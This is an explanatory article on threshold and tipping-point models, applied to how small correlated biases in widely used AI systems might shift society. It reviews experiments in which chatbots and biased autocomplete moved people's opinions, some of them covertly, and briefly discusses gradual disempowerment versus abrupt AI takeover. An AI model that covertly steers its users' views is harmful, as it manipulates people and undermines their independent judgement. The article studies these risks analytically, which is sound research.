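# Threshold and tipping-point models of small correlated AI influences on society

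## What is a social tipping point, and why ask about AI?

A social tipping point is the point at which a small further push moves a population from one settled pattern of behaviour to a very different one. People have used the idea to explain changing neighbourhoods, strikes, bank runs and revolutions. Most formal work on it uses threshold models, in which each person decides whether to do something based partly on how many others already do it. These models can also help us study AI's influence, since more than a billion people now take information and advice from a handful of AI systems. A mild bias in those systems, repeated across very many decisions, might change society roughly in proportion to the size of the bias, or by far more.

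### Two crowds that differ by one person

The standard example is a riot. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square who differ in how many others must be rioting before they join. One will riot even if nobody else does, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to someone who waits for 99 others. The first person breaks a window, the second joins, those two are enough for the third, and the riot grows one person at a time until all 100 have joined.

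If the person who needed one companion is replaced by someone who needs two, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody else joins because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average number of others a person waits for rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, yet the number of rioters falls from 100 to one.

A person's *threshold* is the share of other people who must already be doing something before he or she joins in. (In a crowd of 100, the head count and the percentage are the same.) Granovetter thought of it as the point where the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs. The risk of arrest falls as a riot grows, so even a cautious person may join once enough others have. The *threshold distribution* is how thresholds are spread across the whole population, and it is the only difference between the two crowds.

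An *equilibrium* is a level of participation at which nobody has a reason to change what they are doing. In the gapped crowd, one rioter is an equilibrium because only the instigator has a threshold of 1 or lower. All 100 people rioting is also an equilibrium, since everyone's threshold is met, but no number in between is. If an outsider broke a second window, the two people with a threshold of 2 would join, then the person with a threshold of 3, and eventually the whole crowd. The gapped crowd therefore has a tipping point at two rioters, and with one rioter it is just below that point. The unbroken crowd has only one equilibrium, at 100.

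The riot grows through *positive feedback*, in which each new rioter makes rioting more attractive to the remaining bystanders. Negative feedback works the other way, as when later arrivals find a beach crowded and go home, and it tends to keep a population near where it started.

Granovetter warned that outcomes are poor evidence of what individuals want. A newspaper would describe the crowd with an unbroken run of thresholds as a mob of radicals, and the crowd with a gap as solid citizens watching one troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. He expected this to be true of any choice between two options whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others choose each, such as strikes, voting, migration and walking out of a boring lecture.

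Both crowds are contrived, and the full riot is fragile. Suppose that in a large city one percent of people hold each threshold from 0 to 99, and that crowds of 100 gather at random. Granovetter calculated a 37 percent chance that such a crowd contains no instigator, and a further 14 percent chance that it contains one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1. About half of these crowds would therefore end with one rioter or none, and the same city could see a large riot one night and almost no rioting the next without any change in people's grievances. His group also ran simulations in which friends counted for more than strangers. The unbroken crowd then usually stopped at one rioter, while the gapped crowd rarely got past five or ten. Granovetter also found abrupt changes in outcome in crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve, so the effect does not depend on having one person at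 each threshold.

Real-estate operators in American cities already spoke of "tipping a building" when the political scientist Morton Grodzins published *Metropolitan Segregation* in Scientific American (1957). He described white residents who would accept a few Black neighbours but began to leave once the proportion passed a "tip point". The economist Thomas Schelling expressed this observation mathematically in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), where individual choices about neighbours can produce exaggerated separation even if no one intends it. Granovetter credited Schelling with the idea of a behavioural threshold and extended it to collective behaviour in general.

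### Three ways to respond to a shared nudge

A *shared nudge* is a small push in one direction that reaches many people at once. In a threshold model, it lowers everyone's threshold by the same amount, δ. In the gapped crowd, lowering every threshold by half a person changes nothing, because there is still nobody willing to join a lone rioter. If every threshold falls by a whole person, the two people who were waiting for two others need only one. They join the instigator, and the other 97 follow.

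Most populations are less brittle and can respond in broadly three ways. A made-up example shows the difference. A tenth of a population already does something, and a nudge directly persuades a few percent more, who were already close to joining.

If people pay no attention to one another, participation rises by exactly the number of people the nudge persuades, and a nudge twice as strong raises it twice as much. On a graph of participation against the strength of the nudge, this *proportional* response is a straight, shallow line.

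Suppose instead that people do watch one another, and that every two people who join bring in one more. A nudge that directly persuades 1 percent then brings in a further half percent, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of 2 percent. This is *smooth amplification*. Social influence enlarges the effect, here doubling it, but the effect still grows gradually with the size of the nudge. The line on the graph is steeper and might bend in a real population, but it has no break.

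A *jump* requires stronger influence at some level of participation. Suppose the population behaves exactly as in the smooth case until participation reaches 16 percent. Above that level, every ten joiners bring in twelve more, until participation reaches 76 percent, after which new joiners bring in nobody else. The curve rises gently, turns vertical, and then continues along a high plateau.

| Directly persuaded by the nudge | Final participation: proportional | Final participation: smooth amplification | Final participation: jump |
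|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 11% | 12% | 12% |
| 2% | 12% | 14% | 14% |
| 3% | 13% | 16% | 16% |
| 4% | 14% | 18% | 89% |

The last two columns are identical until the final row. Someone who had tested this population with nudges of 1, 2 and 3 percent would have found a doubling each time and had good reason to forecast 18 percent for the next nudge. Past responses to small pushes are therefore weak evidence about the response to slightly larger ones, at least if all the past pushes fell short of the tipping point. The location of that point depends on the slope of the threshold distribution, which also determines which column a population belongs in.

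"Jump" refers to the size of the response, not its speed. In the example, once participation passes 16 percent, each round of recruits is only a fifth larger than the one before. If a round takes a month, participation reaches about 23 percent after seven months, 42 percent after a year and 89 percent after a year and a half. This would be a tipping event even though it would look like a trend to people living through it, because a slightly weaker nudge would have left participation at 16 percent.

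### Why AI raises the question

Writers on AI risk already disagree about how smooth such change would be. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, contrast the usual picture of an abrupt AI takeover with a slow erosion of human influence over the economy, culture and states, produced by "the cumulative effect of many smaller shifts". They leave the location of any tipping points as an open research question. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that feedback in this account only reinforces the drift. He thinks public resistance and political conflict would probably intervene, and that the path could branch, reverse or shift abruptly. His claim about feedback goes a little too far, since Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether states, markets and culture could hold one another in check, and argue that the checks may backfire. But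 slow causes can produce abrupt change through positive feedback, so an account that relies on it so heavily needs some reason to expect gradual change.

Small AI biases are worth taking seriously because so many people use the same few systems. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). That is about one person in seven worldwide. CTV News gave a figure of 900 million for late February and reported that the company's models also reach more than two million businesses. User counts are a poor measure of influence, since people ask chatbots all sorts of questions and may ignore the answers. But they show that one company's systems could have the same bias in an enormous number of conversations.

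Small errors add up across a population when they point the same way, instead of cancelling. Suppose a million people choose between two options, each equally likely to pick either. If each has a private adviser who leans two percentage points towards one option or the other at random, about 500,000 people still choose the first option, give or take 500 or so by chance. If they all consult a single adviser who leans two points towards the first option, about 520,000 choose it. No individual would notice the difference, but the total has moved by forty times the usual chance variation.

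Having several systems to choose from reduces the shift much less when their leans are correlated. If the million people divide evenly among k advisers whose leans have a correlation of ρ with one another, the typical shift is 2 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) percentage points. With ten advisers and no correlation, that is about 6,300 people in the million. With ten advisers and a correlation of 0.5, it is about 14,800, and increasing the number of advisers to a hundred lowers it only to 14,200. Competition between AI companies would protect a population from shared errors only to the extent that their systems err independently.

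An older version of this worry concerns election forecasts. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* reports that Herbert Simon worked out in 1954 what happens when voters respond to a forecast of their own votes. More than one forecast may come true if the public believes it, and a trusted forecaster could in principle choose the winner. An AI assistant that much of an electorate consults could end up in a similar position without anyone planning it.

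Granovetter's models take people's thresholds as given. An AI system that makes an action seem a little safer or more normal changes those thresholds for many people at once. The 20,000 extra choices in the example are therefore only the direct effect, shown in the left-hand column of the table. If the million people also watch what the others do, the final number depends on how many were already close to joining. Researchers still dispute how often real populations are near a tipping point.

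## How strong are the nudges AI systems give, and do they point the same way?

The direct effect of a shared AI bias on a population, before people influence one another, depends on how much each system changes its users' views or choices and on how closely the biases of different systems agree. Researchers have measured both, mostly with paid participants and models that have since been replaced.

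### How far one system moves one person

Autocomplete is probably the least conspicuous kind of AI influence. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that favoured one side, and both their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned that way.

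*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments in which Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote unaided, another saw autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and a third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, the autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the unaided group, while the list had a weaker effect. About 30 percent of the autocomplete group accepted none of the suggestions, yet their views shifted too.

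The other experiment used GPT-4 and 1,097 people whose opinions the researchers had recorded weeks earlier. Views on the death penalty, felons' voting rights, genetically modified organisms and fracking again moved towards the AI's side, while the control group's did not. Warning people about the bias made no difference. The researchers did not test whether the shift lasted. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that the shift may happen because people who write with an opinionated assistant stop searching their memory for ideas and instead evaluate and elaborate on what the assistant offers.

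Conversations can move opinion by similar amounts when researchers instruct the AI to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 77,000 responses from UK adults who discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Average agreement with the AI's assigned position was 9.4 points higher on a scale of 0 to 100 than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes a similar test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for immigration. It moved people 0.363 points on a five-point scale compared with a placebo, and 0.206 points remained after five weeks.

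People with firm views seem harder to persuade. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe a controlled experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the AI's candidate rose by only 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that remained a month later. Voters had probably thought less about psychedelic drugs than about Trump, and in a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise them, the shift exceeded ten points.

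The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, though these too now have successors. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Among the 2,782 people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders, including champion debaters, had started at 7.3 points and was no longer detectable.

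The table rescales these results so that the full range of each original scale equals 100 points. The conversion is rough, since one step on a five-point scale may not mean the same as 25 points on a finer one.

| Experiment | People or responses | Shift at once (points of 100) | Shift remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased autocomplete on school testing (Dolan) | 1,485 people | about 12 | not measured |
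| Chatbot favouring immigration (*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*) | 5,198 people | 9 | 5 after five weeks |
| Chatbot backing a presidential candidate (Vargiu and Nai) | over 2,300 people | 2 to 3 | about 1 after a month |
| Chatbots on UK policy, 2025 (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 76,977 responses | 9.4 on average | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect after a month |
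| Chatbots on UK policy, 2026 (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 2,782 people at follow-up | 12.9 | 1.9 after five to ten months |

Most of these figures overstate the effect of a mild, unintended bias, because the chatbots were instructed to persuade and the typical conversation in the 2026 experiments lasted 14 minutes. Few people outside a paid survey will argue with a chatbot about transport policy for that long. If a tenth of a country's adults did so and each shifted by 9.4 points, the national average would move by about 0.9 points, of which perhaps 0.4 points would remain after a month.

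Frequent contact could make up for some of the fading. Suppose a system nudges its users by 2 points once a month, and 40 percent of the accumulated shift survives to the next month. Their opinions would eventually vary between 1.3 points above their starting level just before each nudge and 3.3 points above it just after. This assumes that repeated nudges add up, which none of these experiments tested. Dolan notes that nobody yet knows whether repeated use of a biased writing assistant compounds its effect.

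Threshold models also depend on what people do, and the evidence on behaviour is thinner. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects in a study of 14,779 UK adults, in which AI systems urged people to sign real petitions or donate money. In 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with a non-political chat. About four and a half months later, they detected no effect on a new donation decision. They also cite earlier evidence that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated.

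None of these experiments measured δ, the amount by which a nudge lowers people's thresholds. A person's survey answer can shift by ten points without changing how many others must act before that person does. A δ of one or two percentage points seems plausible for mild influence on a question people haven't settled, but this is a guess.

### Biases that grow between people and AI

A nudge can change in size if AI systems learn from people and people then learn from the AI. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested one round of this loop in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Fifty people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on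 those answers, and its output was "sad" 65 percent of the time.

The jump happened because the task was ambiguous. Glickman and Sharot retrained the network on accurate answers with a 3-point surplus of "sad", and its bias stayed at 3 points. They then trained it on random answers with the same surplus, and it called every group sad. If the faces don't help a network predict the answers, its best strategy is to choose the more common answer every time, even if that answer is only slightly more common. The same could happen with any AI that learns from noisy human judgements, although language models learn in more complicated ways than this network.

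A new set of people then judged faces and saw the biased network's answer after each of their own. The share of faces they called "sad" rose from 49.9 percent beforehand to an average of 56.3 percent during the interaction, and reached 61.4 percent in the final block of trials. They gave these answers before seeing the network's response to the same face, so they had absorbed the bias rather than simply copied it. When people saw other humans' answers instead, their bias did not grow significantly. People changed their minds in 33 percent of disagreements with the AI, compared with 11 percent of disagreements with a human.

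A bias of 3 points in the first group therefore roughly doubled, to a shift of 6.4 points in the last. The researchers did not retrain the network on the new answers, so they did not test whether further rounds would keep doubling the bias, and the "snowball effect" they describe remains an extrapolation beyond the first round. The first group's bias was also mostly an early mistake, which fell from 6.7 points in the first block to 1.9 in the later ones as people practised. Feedback can also help, since people who worked with an accurate algorithm on a different task became more accurate.

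Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85 percent of the results showed White men. After seeing some of these pictures, participants more often picked a White man when asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. The choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns did not change.

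### Do different systems err alike?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI models make the same mistakes, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Two models always agree when both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both got wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random guessing.

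Models from the same company made the same mistakes more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. The models Kim and colleagues tested are now out of date, but this last pattern suggests that progress alone will not make systems more independent.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 percent expected if the firms had ranked them randomly and independently. Part of this gap is harmless, because weak applicants should rank low at most firms.

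The applicant problem is a general one, because models can agree when they share a quirk, but also when a question has an easy right answer or a very tempting wrong one. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same two leaderboards with a baseline that allows for the difficulty of each question and the appeal of each answer. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

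Jo and colleagues' method can hide shared errors, however. When they estimated question difficulty from OpenAI models alone, those models looked independent of one another, because any mistake they all made was attributed to a hard question. The similarity became visible again when models from other companies were added. Jo and colleagues consider the evidence from Helm inconclusive because its models may be too alike to reveal shared errors. On Hugging Face, some shared behaviour remains after accounting for difficulty. Models there fall into two clusters that correspond more closely to who developed them than to overall accuracy or skill in particular subjects.

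Newer evidence also shows models agreeing on wrong answers somewhat more often than chance predicts. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gave ten sets of test questions to 38 models, including GPT-5.6. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was, and so how much agreement to expect by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum possible, pairs averaged between about 0.09 and 0.17, depending on how differently the two models wrote. These scores may be too low, because an error that all 38 models share would be counted as chance agreement.

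The choice of baseline matters more for some purposes than for others. Someone who wants to know whether switching to another AI company would protect them needs to separate errors caused by quirks the systems share from errors caused by hard questions. But a million people who receive the same wrong answer get the same push whatever caused the error. The baseline then affects how much of that push to blame on AI, because human advisers might have made the same tempting mistake.

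Forecasts give a more direct measure of whether the nudges point the same way. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now superseded, to estimate the probability of "yes" on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters.

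That 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so all forecasters' errors on a question include the same outcome. Suppose half the questions resolve yes, and two forecasters' guesses vary independently around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common lean.

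The size of the shift depends heavily on which correlation is closer to the truth. In the earlier example of a million people split among ten advisers, a correlation of 0.77 between the advisers' leans gives a typical shift of about 17,800 people, close to the effect of a single adviser serving everyone. A correlation of 0.15, near the top of Tieman and Markou's range, gives about 9,700. These are rough bounds because neither study measured the correlation between leans on matters of opinion, but several model families do slant the posts they edit in similar directions.

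Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. For 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, he compared the community's forecasts from before that month with those from February 2023 onwards. The forecasts had moved towards what the models would later predict, but they had also moved towards the truth. After he adjusted for this, the community had closed about 2 percent of the gap to the models' predictions, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero (confidence interval −3 to 7 percent).

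This result is weak evidence about the general public. Metaculus forecasters were far more accurate than any of the three models, so they had little reason to defer to the models, and few people had built AI into their routine by early 2023. The study also had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed. Reaching the customary 80 percent would take roughly 1,300 questions if precision improves with the square root of the sample, well above the 500 or so that Spiro suggests would be enough.

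## When does a small shift in everyone's threshold move a crowd a little, and when a lot?

Mild AI influence might lower people's thresholds by a point or two, or by much less. How far this moves a population depends mainly on how many people have thresholds just above the current level of participation.

### What one point of nudge adds

Suppose everyone can see what share r of a population takes part in something. The people who take part next are those with thresholds of r or lower, a share written F(r). Participation stops changing when r = F(r), so the solutions of this equation are the equilibria. Granovetter found them by plotting F and looking for where it crosses the diagonal line F(r) = r. If the curve is flatter than the diagonal at a crossing, small disturbances die out and the equilibrium is stable.

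Lowering every threshold by δ has the same effect as showing everyone a crowd δ points larger than the real one. The equilibrium condition becomes r = F(r + δ).

The effect builds up in rounds. Let f be the slope of F near the equilibrium. It gives the percentage of the population whose thresholds lie within the next point. The nudge directly brings in f × δ. Those recruits enlarge the crowd, which brings in another f² × δ, then f³ × δ, and so on. If f is below 1, the rounds shrink and add up to:

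change in participation = δ × f / (1 − f)

Differentiating r = F(r + δ) gives the same answer. A one-point nudge adds one point to participation when f is 0.5, four points when f is 0.8, nine when f is 0.9, and ninety-nine when f is 0.99. As f approaches 1, each recruit brings in almost one more, and the response grows without limit. When f reaches 1 at the low equilibrium, the curve touches the diagonal without crossing it. Any further nudge lifts the curve off the diagonal there, so the low equilibrium disappears and participation climbs until the curve meets the diagonal again, possibly at a much higher level.

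The formula treats f as constant, so it generally holds only for nudges too small to change f much. When thresholds are spread evenly, f is constant and the formula is exact. *Threshold Models* (2009), a textbook chapter, spreads thresholds evenly from −40 to 120 points, where people with thresholds below 0 always take part and people with thresholds above 100 never do. The slope is 5/8 everywhere, and two-thirds of the population takes part. By the formula, each point of nudge adds 5/3 points, so a three-point nudge adds five and a six-point nudge adds ten.

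Before anyone is replaced, Granovetter's crowd of 100 rioters also has evenly spread thresholds, but they all fall between 0 and 99, so f is exactly 1 at every level. This is why replacing one person could stop the riot. With negative feedback, each round partly undoes the one before, and the population moves by less than the nudge's direct effect.

### The same nudge in two populations

Real thresholds probably bunch around some typical value, so a bell curve is a more natural assumption than an even spread. In a *clustered* population with a mean threshold of 25 points and a standard deviation of 12, about two-thirds of people have thresholds between 13 and 37. In a *diverse* population with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50, about 16 percent of people would take part whatever others did, and another 16 percent never would.

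The table below shows the solution of r = F(r + δ) for each population. The forecast column assumes that larger nudges have the same effect per point as a tiny one, which raises r by about 2.6 points for each point of δ.

| Nudge (points) | Clustered: straight-line forecast | Clustered: actual | Diverse: actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.1 | 4.3% | 4.3% | 50.4% |
| 0.2 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 50.8% |
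| 0.3 | 4.8% | 5.3% | 51.2% |
| 0.34 | 4.9% | 5.8% | 51.3% |
| 0.35 | 4.9% | nearly 100% | 51.4% |

In the clustered population, f starts at 0.72. It rises with participation because the crowd reaches people closer to the middle of the bell curve, where thresholds are more densely packed. It reaches 1 when participation is 6.1 percent, which takes a nudge of 0.343 points. In a city of a million people like this, a nudge of 0.35 points would directly persuade about 2,600 people, and about 960,000 would eventually join. Because the nudge is only just large enough, participation would creep past 6 percent over more than a hundred rounds of people reacting to one another before it took off.

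In the diverse population, by contrast, a small nudge adds about four points for each point of nudge. This ratio falls slowly as the nudge grows, so a five-point nudge adds 17 points. Because the amplification is smooth, a test with a small nudge would give a fair forecast of the effect of a larger one.

The clustered population was chosen to be close to its tipping point. If its mean threshold were 30 instead of 25, tipping it would take a nudge of 5.3 points, and with a mean of 50 it would take about 25 points. A population can respond little to a small nudge and still tip under a larger one. *Threshold Models* gives an example with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20, where the stable levels are 3.3 and 99.9 percent. A two-point nudge raises the lower level only to 4.9 percent, a smaller rise than the nudge itself, but a nudge of 4.5 points tips the population.

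### How much diversity rules out a jump

A jump requires f, the slope of the cumulative threshold curve, to reach 1 somewhere. If thresholds are normally distributed, the curve is steepest at the mean, where its slope is 0.399 divided by the standard deviation (written as a fraction, so that 50 points is 0.5). If the standard deviation is more than about 40 points, the slope is below 1 everywhere. The curve then crosses the diagonal only once, whatever the mean, and no nudge of any size can produce a jump.

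A standard deviation of 40 points is a lot of diversity. With a mean of 50, it implies that about a fifth of people would either act or refuse regardless of what anyone else did. A population just past this limit could still be very sensitive. With a standard deviation of 41 points, the share of people acting changes, at its steepest, by about 36 points for each one-point shift in everyone's threshold, which people living through it might find hard to distinguish from a jump.

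More varied thresholds can also bring a crowd closer to a sudden jump in participation. Granovetter kept the mean threshold of a crowd of 100 at 25 and raised the standard deviation. The equilibrium number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. At higher standard deviations it declined towards 50, because when thresholds vary very widely, about half the people have thresholds below 0 and the rest above 100.

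Granovetter's jump and the one in the table are the same event. Raising the standard deviation of thresholds from 12 to 12.2 and moving the whole distribution down by a third of a point both put a few more people at the low end, which lifts the curve off the diagonal at about six percent participation. Granovetter remarked that such a discontinuity had no obvious sociological explanation, and that a cause this slight would never get the credit for its effect. Slightly more diversity in thresholds can set off a jump by supplying the instigators that a clustered population lacks, but much more diversity makes jumps impossible.

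All these examples end with almost nobody or almost everybody taking part, which is rare in life. Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2019) raise this objection in *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* and address it by dividing the population into people who certainly act, people who never will, and contingent people who respond to others. Only the contingent people have thresholds, so f shrinks in proportion to their share. The jump still happens, but people who never act make it smaller and harder to trigger. If they were a tenth of the clustered population, it would take a nudge of about one point to tip it instead of 0.34, and participation would stop at 90 percent.

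Wiedermann and colleagues also studied where thresholds come from, using network simulations in which every contingent person joined once the same fraction of their contacts had joined. Because people have different contacts, the share of the whole population that had joined before each person did still varied widely. Researchers who want to know how much thresholds vary in a population therefore need to look at its social networks as well as its opinions.

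### Leanings, public influence and imitation

Thresholds are difficult to observe, which makes the 40-point limit hard to test directly. Michard and Bouchaud, in *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, used an equivalent model that can be compared with records of real changes. It comes from physics, where it describes how a magnet's atoms flip as an outside field grows. In the social version, each person chooses between two options, and three things added together determine the choice:

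- a private leaning, which differs from person to person and does not change
- a public influence, written P here, which is the same for everyone and changes slowly, such as the price of a product or the general mood
- imitation, which is the average choice of the population multiplied by a strength J

A person takes the action when the total is above zero. A shared nudge is a small rise in P, which lowers everyone's threshold by the same amount. Stronger imitation brings the thresholds closer together because private leanings then count for less.

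When imitation is weak, the average choice changes smoothly with public influence, P, but faster than it would if people ignored one another. This amplification is greatest where the most people are undecided. Once the strength of imitation, J, exceeds a critical value, the average choice can jump even though P changes smoothly. The critical value is proportional to the spread of private leanings, so jumps require stronger imitation in a more diverse population. For bell-shaped leanings, it is about 1.25 times their standard deviation, which is the 40-point limit in different units.

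The model assumes that everyone reacts to the average of the whole population. Bouchaud (2012), in *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena*, argues that this is realistic where the average is public, as with book sales or opinion polls. The assumption is less realistic for habits that people see only among their friends.

Michard and Bouchaud looked for evidence of imitation in the speed of changes. If people ignored one another, a change with a peak half as wide would be twice as fast at its peak. Near the critical strength of imitation, the model predicts that it would be only about 1.6 times as fast, because less of the total change happens during the peak. The height of the peak then varies as its width to the power −2/3 instead of −1. This prediction doesn't depend on the exact distribution of private leanings, which nobody had measured.

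They tested it on falling birth rates, the spread of mobile phones, and how applause dies away. For the applause, they used unprocessed recordings of two concerts in the same Paris studio, each with an audience of about 1,000. Some countries changed much more sharply than others. West Germany's birth rate, for example, fell steeply over a short period, while Portugal's declined slowly.

| Data | Cases | Exponent found (0.67 predicted near the critical point, 1 without imitation) |
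|---|---|---|
| Birth rates, 1950–2000 | 12 European countries | 0.71 ± 0.11 |
| Mobile phones in use, 1994–2003 | 5 European countries | 0.62 ± 0.07 |
| Endings of applause | 17 recordings | 0.64 ± 0.07 |

All three results are closer to the prediction with imitation than to the prediction without it. Michard and Bouchaud acknowledged that the data are noisy and no single case is very impressive, so they based their argument on the agreement among three very different cases. Five countries is a very small sample, and the margins of error reflect only the uncertainty in fitting the line. Errors in measuring the widths could also lower the exponents. A fourth test, on crime in American states, was inconclusive because crime had changed in almost the same way across the states.

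The results on births and phones support smooth amplification, and neither data set contains a jump. Phone sales could not have jumped, since companies can sell only so many phones in a month. Only applause changed abruptly. In some recordings it faded over more than ten seconds, but in two it stopped in less than one, about as fast as the equipment could detect. People listen to the general noise and don't want to be the last one clapping, so their behavior is almost pure imitation. That makes applause a good test of the mechanism, but we can't infer much from it about how often norms or markets jump.

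In a much larger test, *Universality, criticality and complexity of information propagation in social media*, Notarmuzi, Castellano and colleagues (2021) analysed about 900 million posts and other events on six social media platforms, including Twitter, Telegram and Weibo. They grouped the uses of each hashtag into bursts. Burst sizes followed nearly the same pattern on every platform, with many small bursts and a few enormous ones. This pattern matched the magnet model's prediction at its critical point, although the durations fitted less well. They also fitted individual hashtags to the magnet model and to a simpler one in which a single contact can be enough. Nearly 20 percent of the hashtags were within 5 percent of the critical point, and these accounted for 53 percent of all activity.

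If a hashtag is within 5 percent of the critical point, a push is amplified roughly twentyfold or more where the response is steepest. If that is right, much of what people see online spreads under conditions where small pushes have large effects. But using a hashtag takes almost no effort and most bursts end quickly, so the finding may not apply to decisions about careers, votes or savings. Selection also inflates the share of activity near the critical point, because hashtags there produce the largest bursts.

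### Unpredictable people and finite crowds

In the models so far, people join exactly when the crowd reaches their threshold. Real people hesitate, misjudge the crowd, or act on a whim. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, tested whether this matters by giving each person a probability of joining that rises as the crowd approaches their threshold. Someone whose threshold is 10 points above the crowd's current level has a 12 percent chance of joining, and someone whose threshold is 20 points above it has a 2 percent chance. People who have joined can also drop out.

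The simulated groups had 100 people each, with thresholds set at Granovetter's critical values, a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the groups ended with nearly everyone taking part and the rest stalled, depending on who happened to be in the group. When people were slightly unpredictable, every group reached full participation within about 25 rounds, so individual randomness made the collective outcome easier to predict.

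The outcome became insensitive to small differences between groups because all of the groups tipped. Unpredictability works like extra diversity. Adding it to the thresholds raises their effective standard deviation from 12.2 to about 15.2, well past the point at which the low equilibrium disappears. For a large group, this moves the tipping point from a mean threshold of 25 to about 29. A small nudge would still have a huge effect on a group near the new tipping point, so the result doesn't show that crowds have become more stable.

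Enough randomness in people's decisions eliminates jumps. Bouchaud's review describes a model in which identical people make noisy decisions, and the population can settle into two different states only if imitation is strong relative to the noise. In Macy and Evtushenko's groups, the random element would have to be nearly five times as wide to rule out jumps at every mean threshold.

Macy and Evtushenko also found that some groups with too few instigators, which would always have failed if people had followed their thresholds exactly, succeeded because somebody acted before their threshold was reached. They call this effect *spontaneous instigation*. Dropouts never caused a group to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. The effects were stronger in groups of 1,000 and much weaker in groups of ten, where there are few people who might act early by mistake.

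The size of a crowd matters even if everyone follows a fixed threshold, because a finite crowd is a random sample. Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, derived the exact probability that a riot begun by one instigator stops at any given size. When the others' thresholds are drawn at random from a uniform distribution, the average final share of rioters in a crowd of N people is about √(π/(2N)), or about 12.5 percent for a crowd of 100 and 0.13 percent for a crowd of a million.

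Ishikawa and Fontanari (2026) extended the solution to crowds that begin with a substantial group of committed activists. In their main example, where the other thresholds follow a symmetric hump-shaped curve, the critical share of activists is one-ninth of the population. Just below it, the movement stalls at about a quarter of the population, and just above it, everyone joins. In a finite crowd, either outcome is possible over a range of shares near this point, and the range narrows with the square root of the crowd's size. By their formula, the chance of tipping in a crowd of 10,000 rises from 10 to 90 percent as the activists' share goes from about 10.6 to 11.6 percent. In a crowd of a million, the same rise takes an increase of only a tenth of a percentage point.

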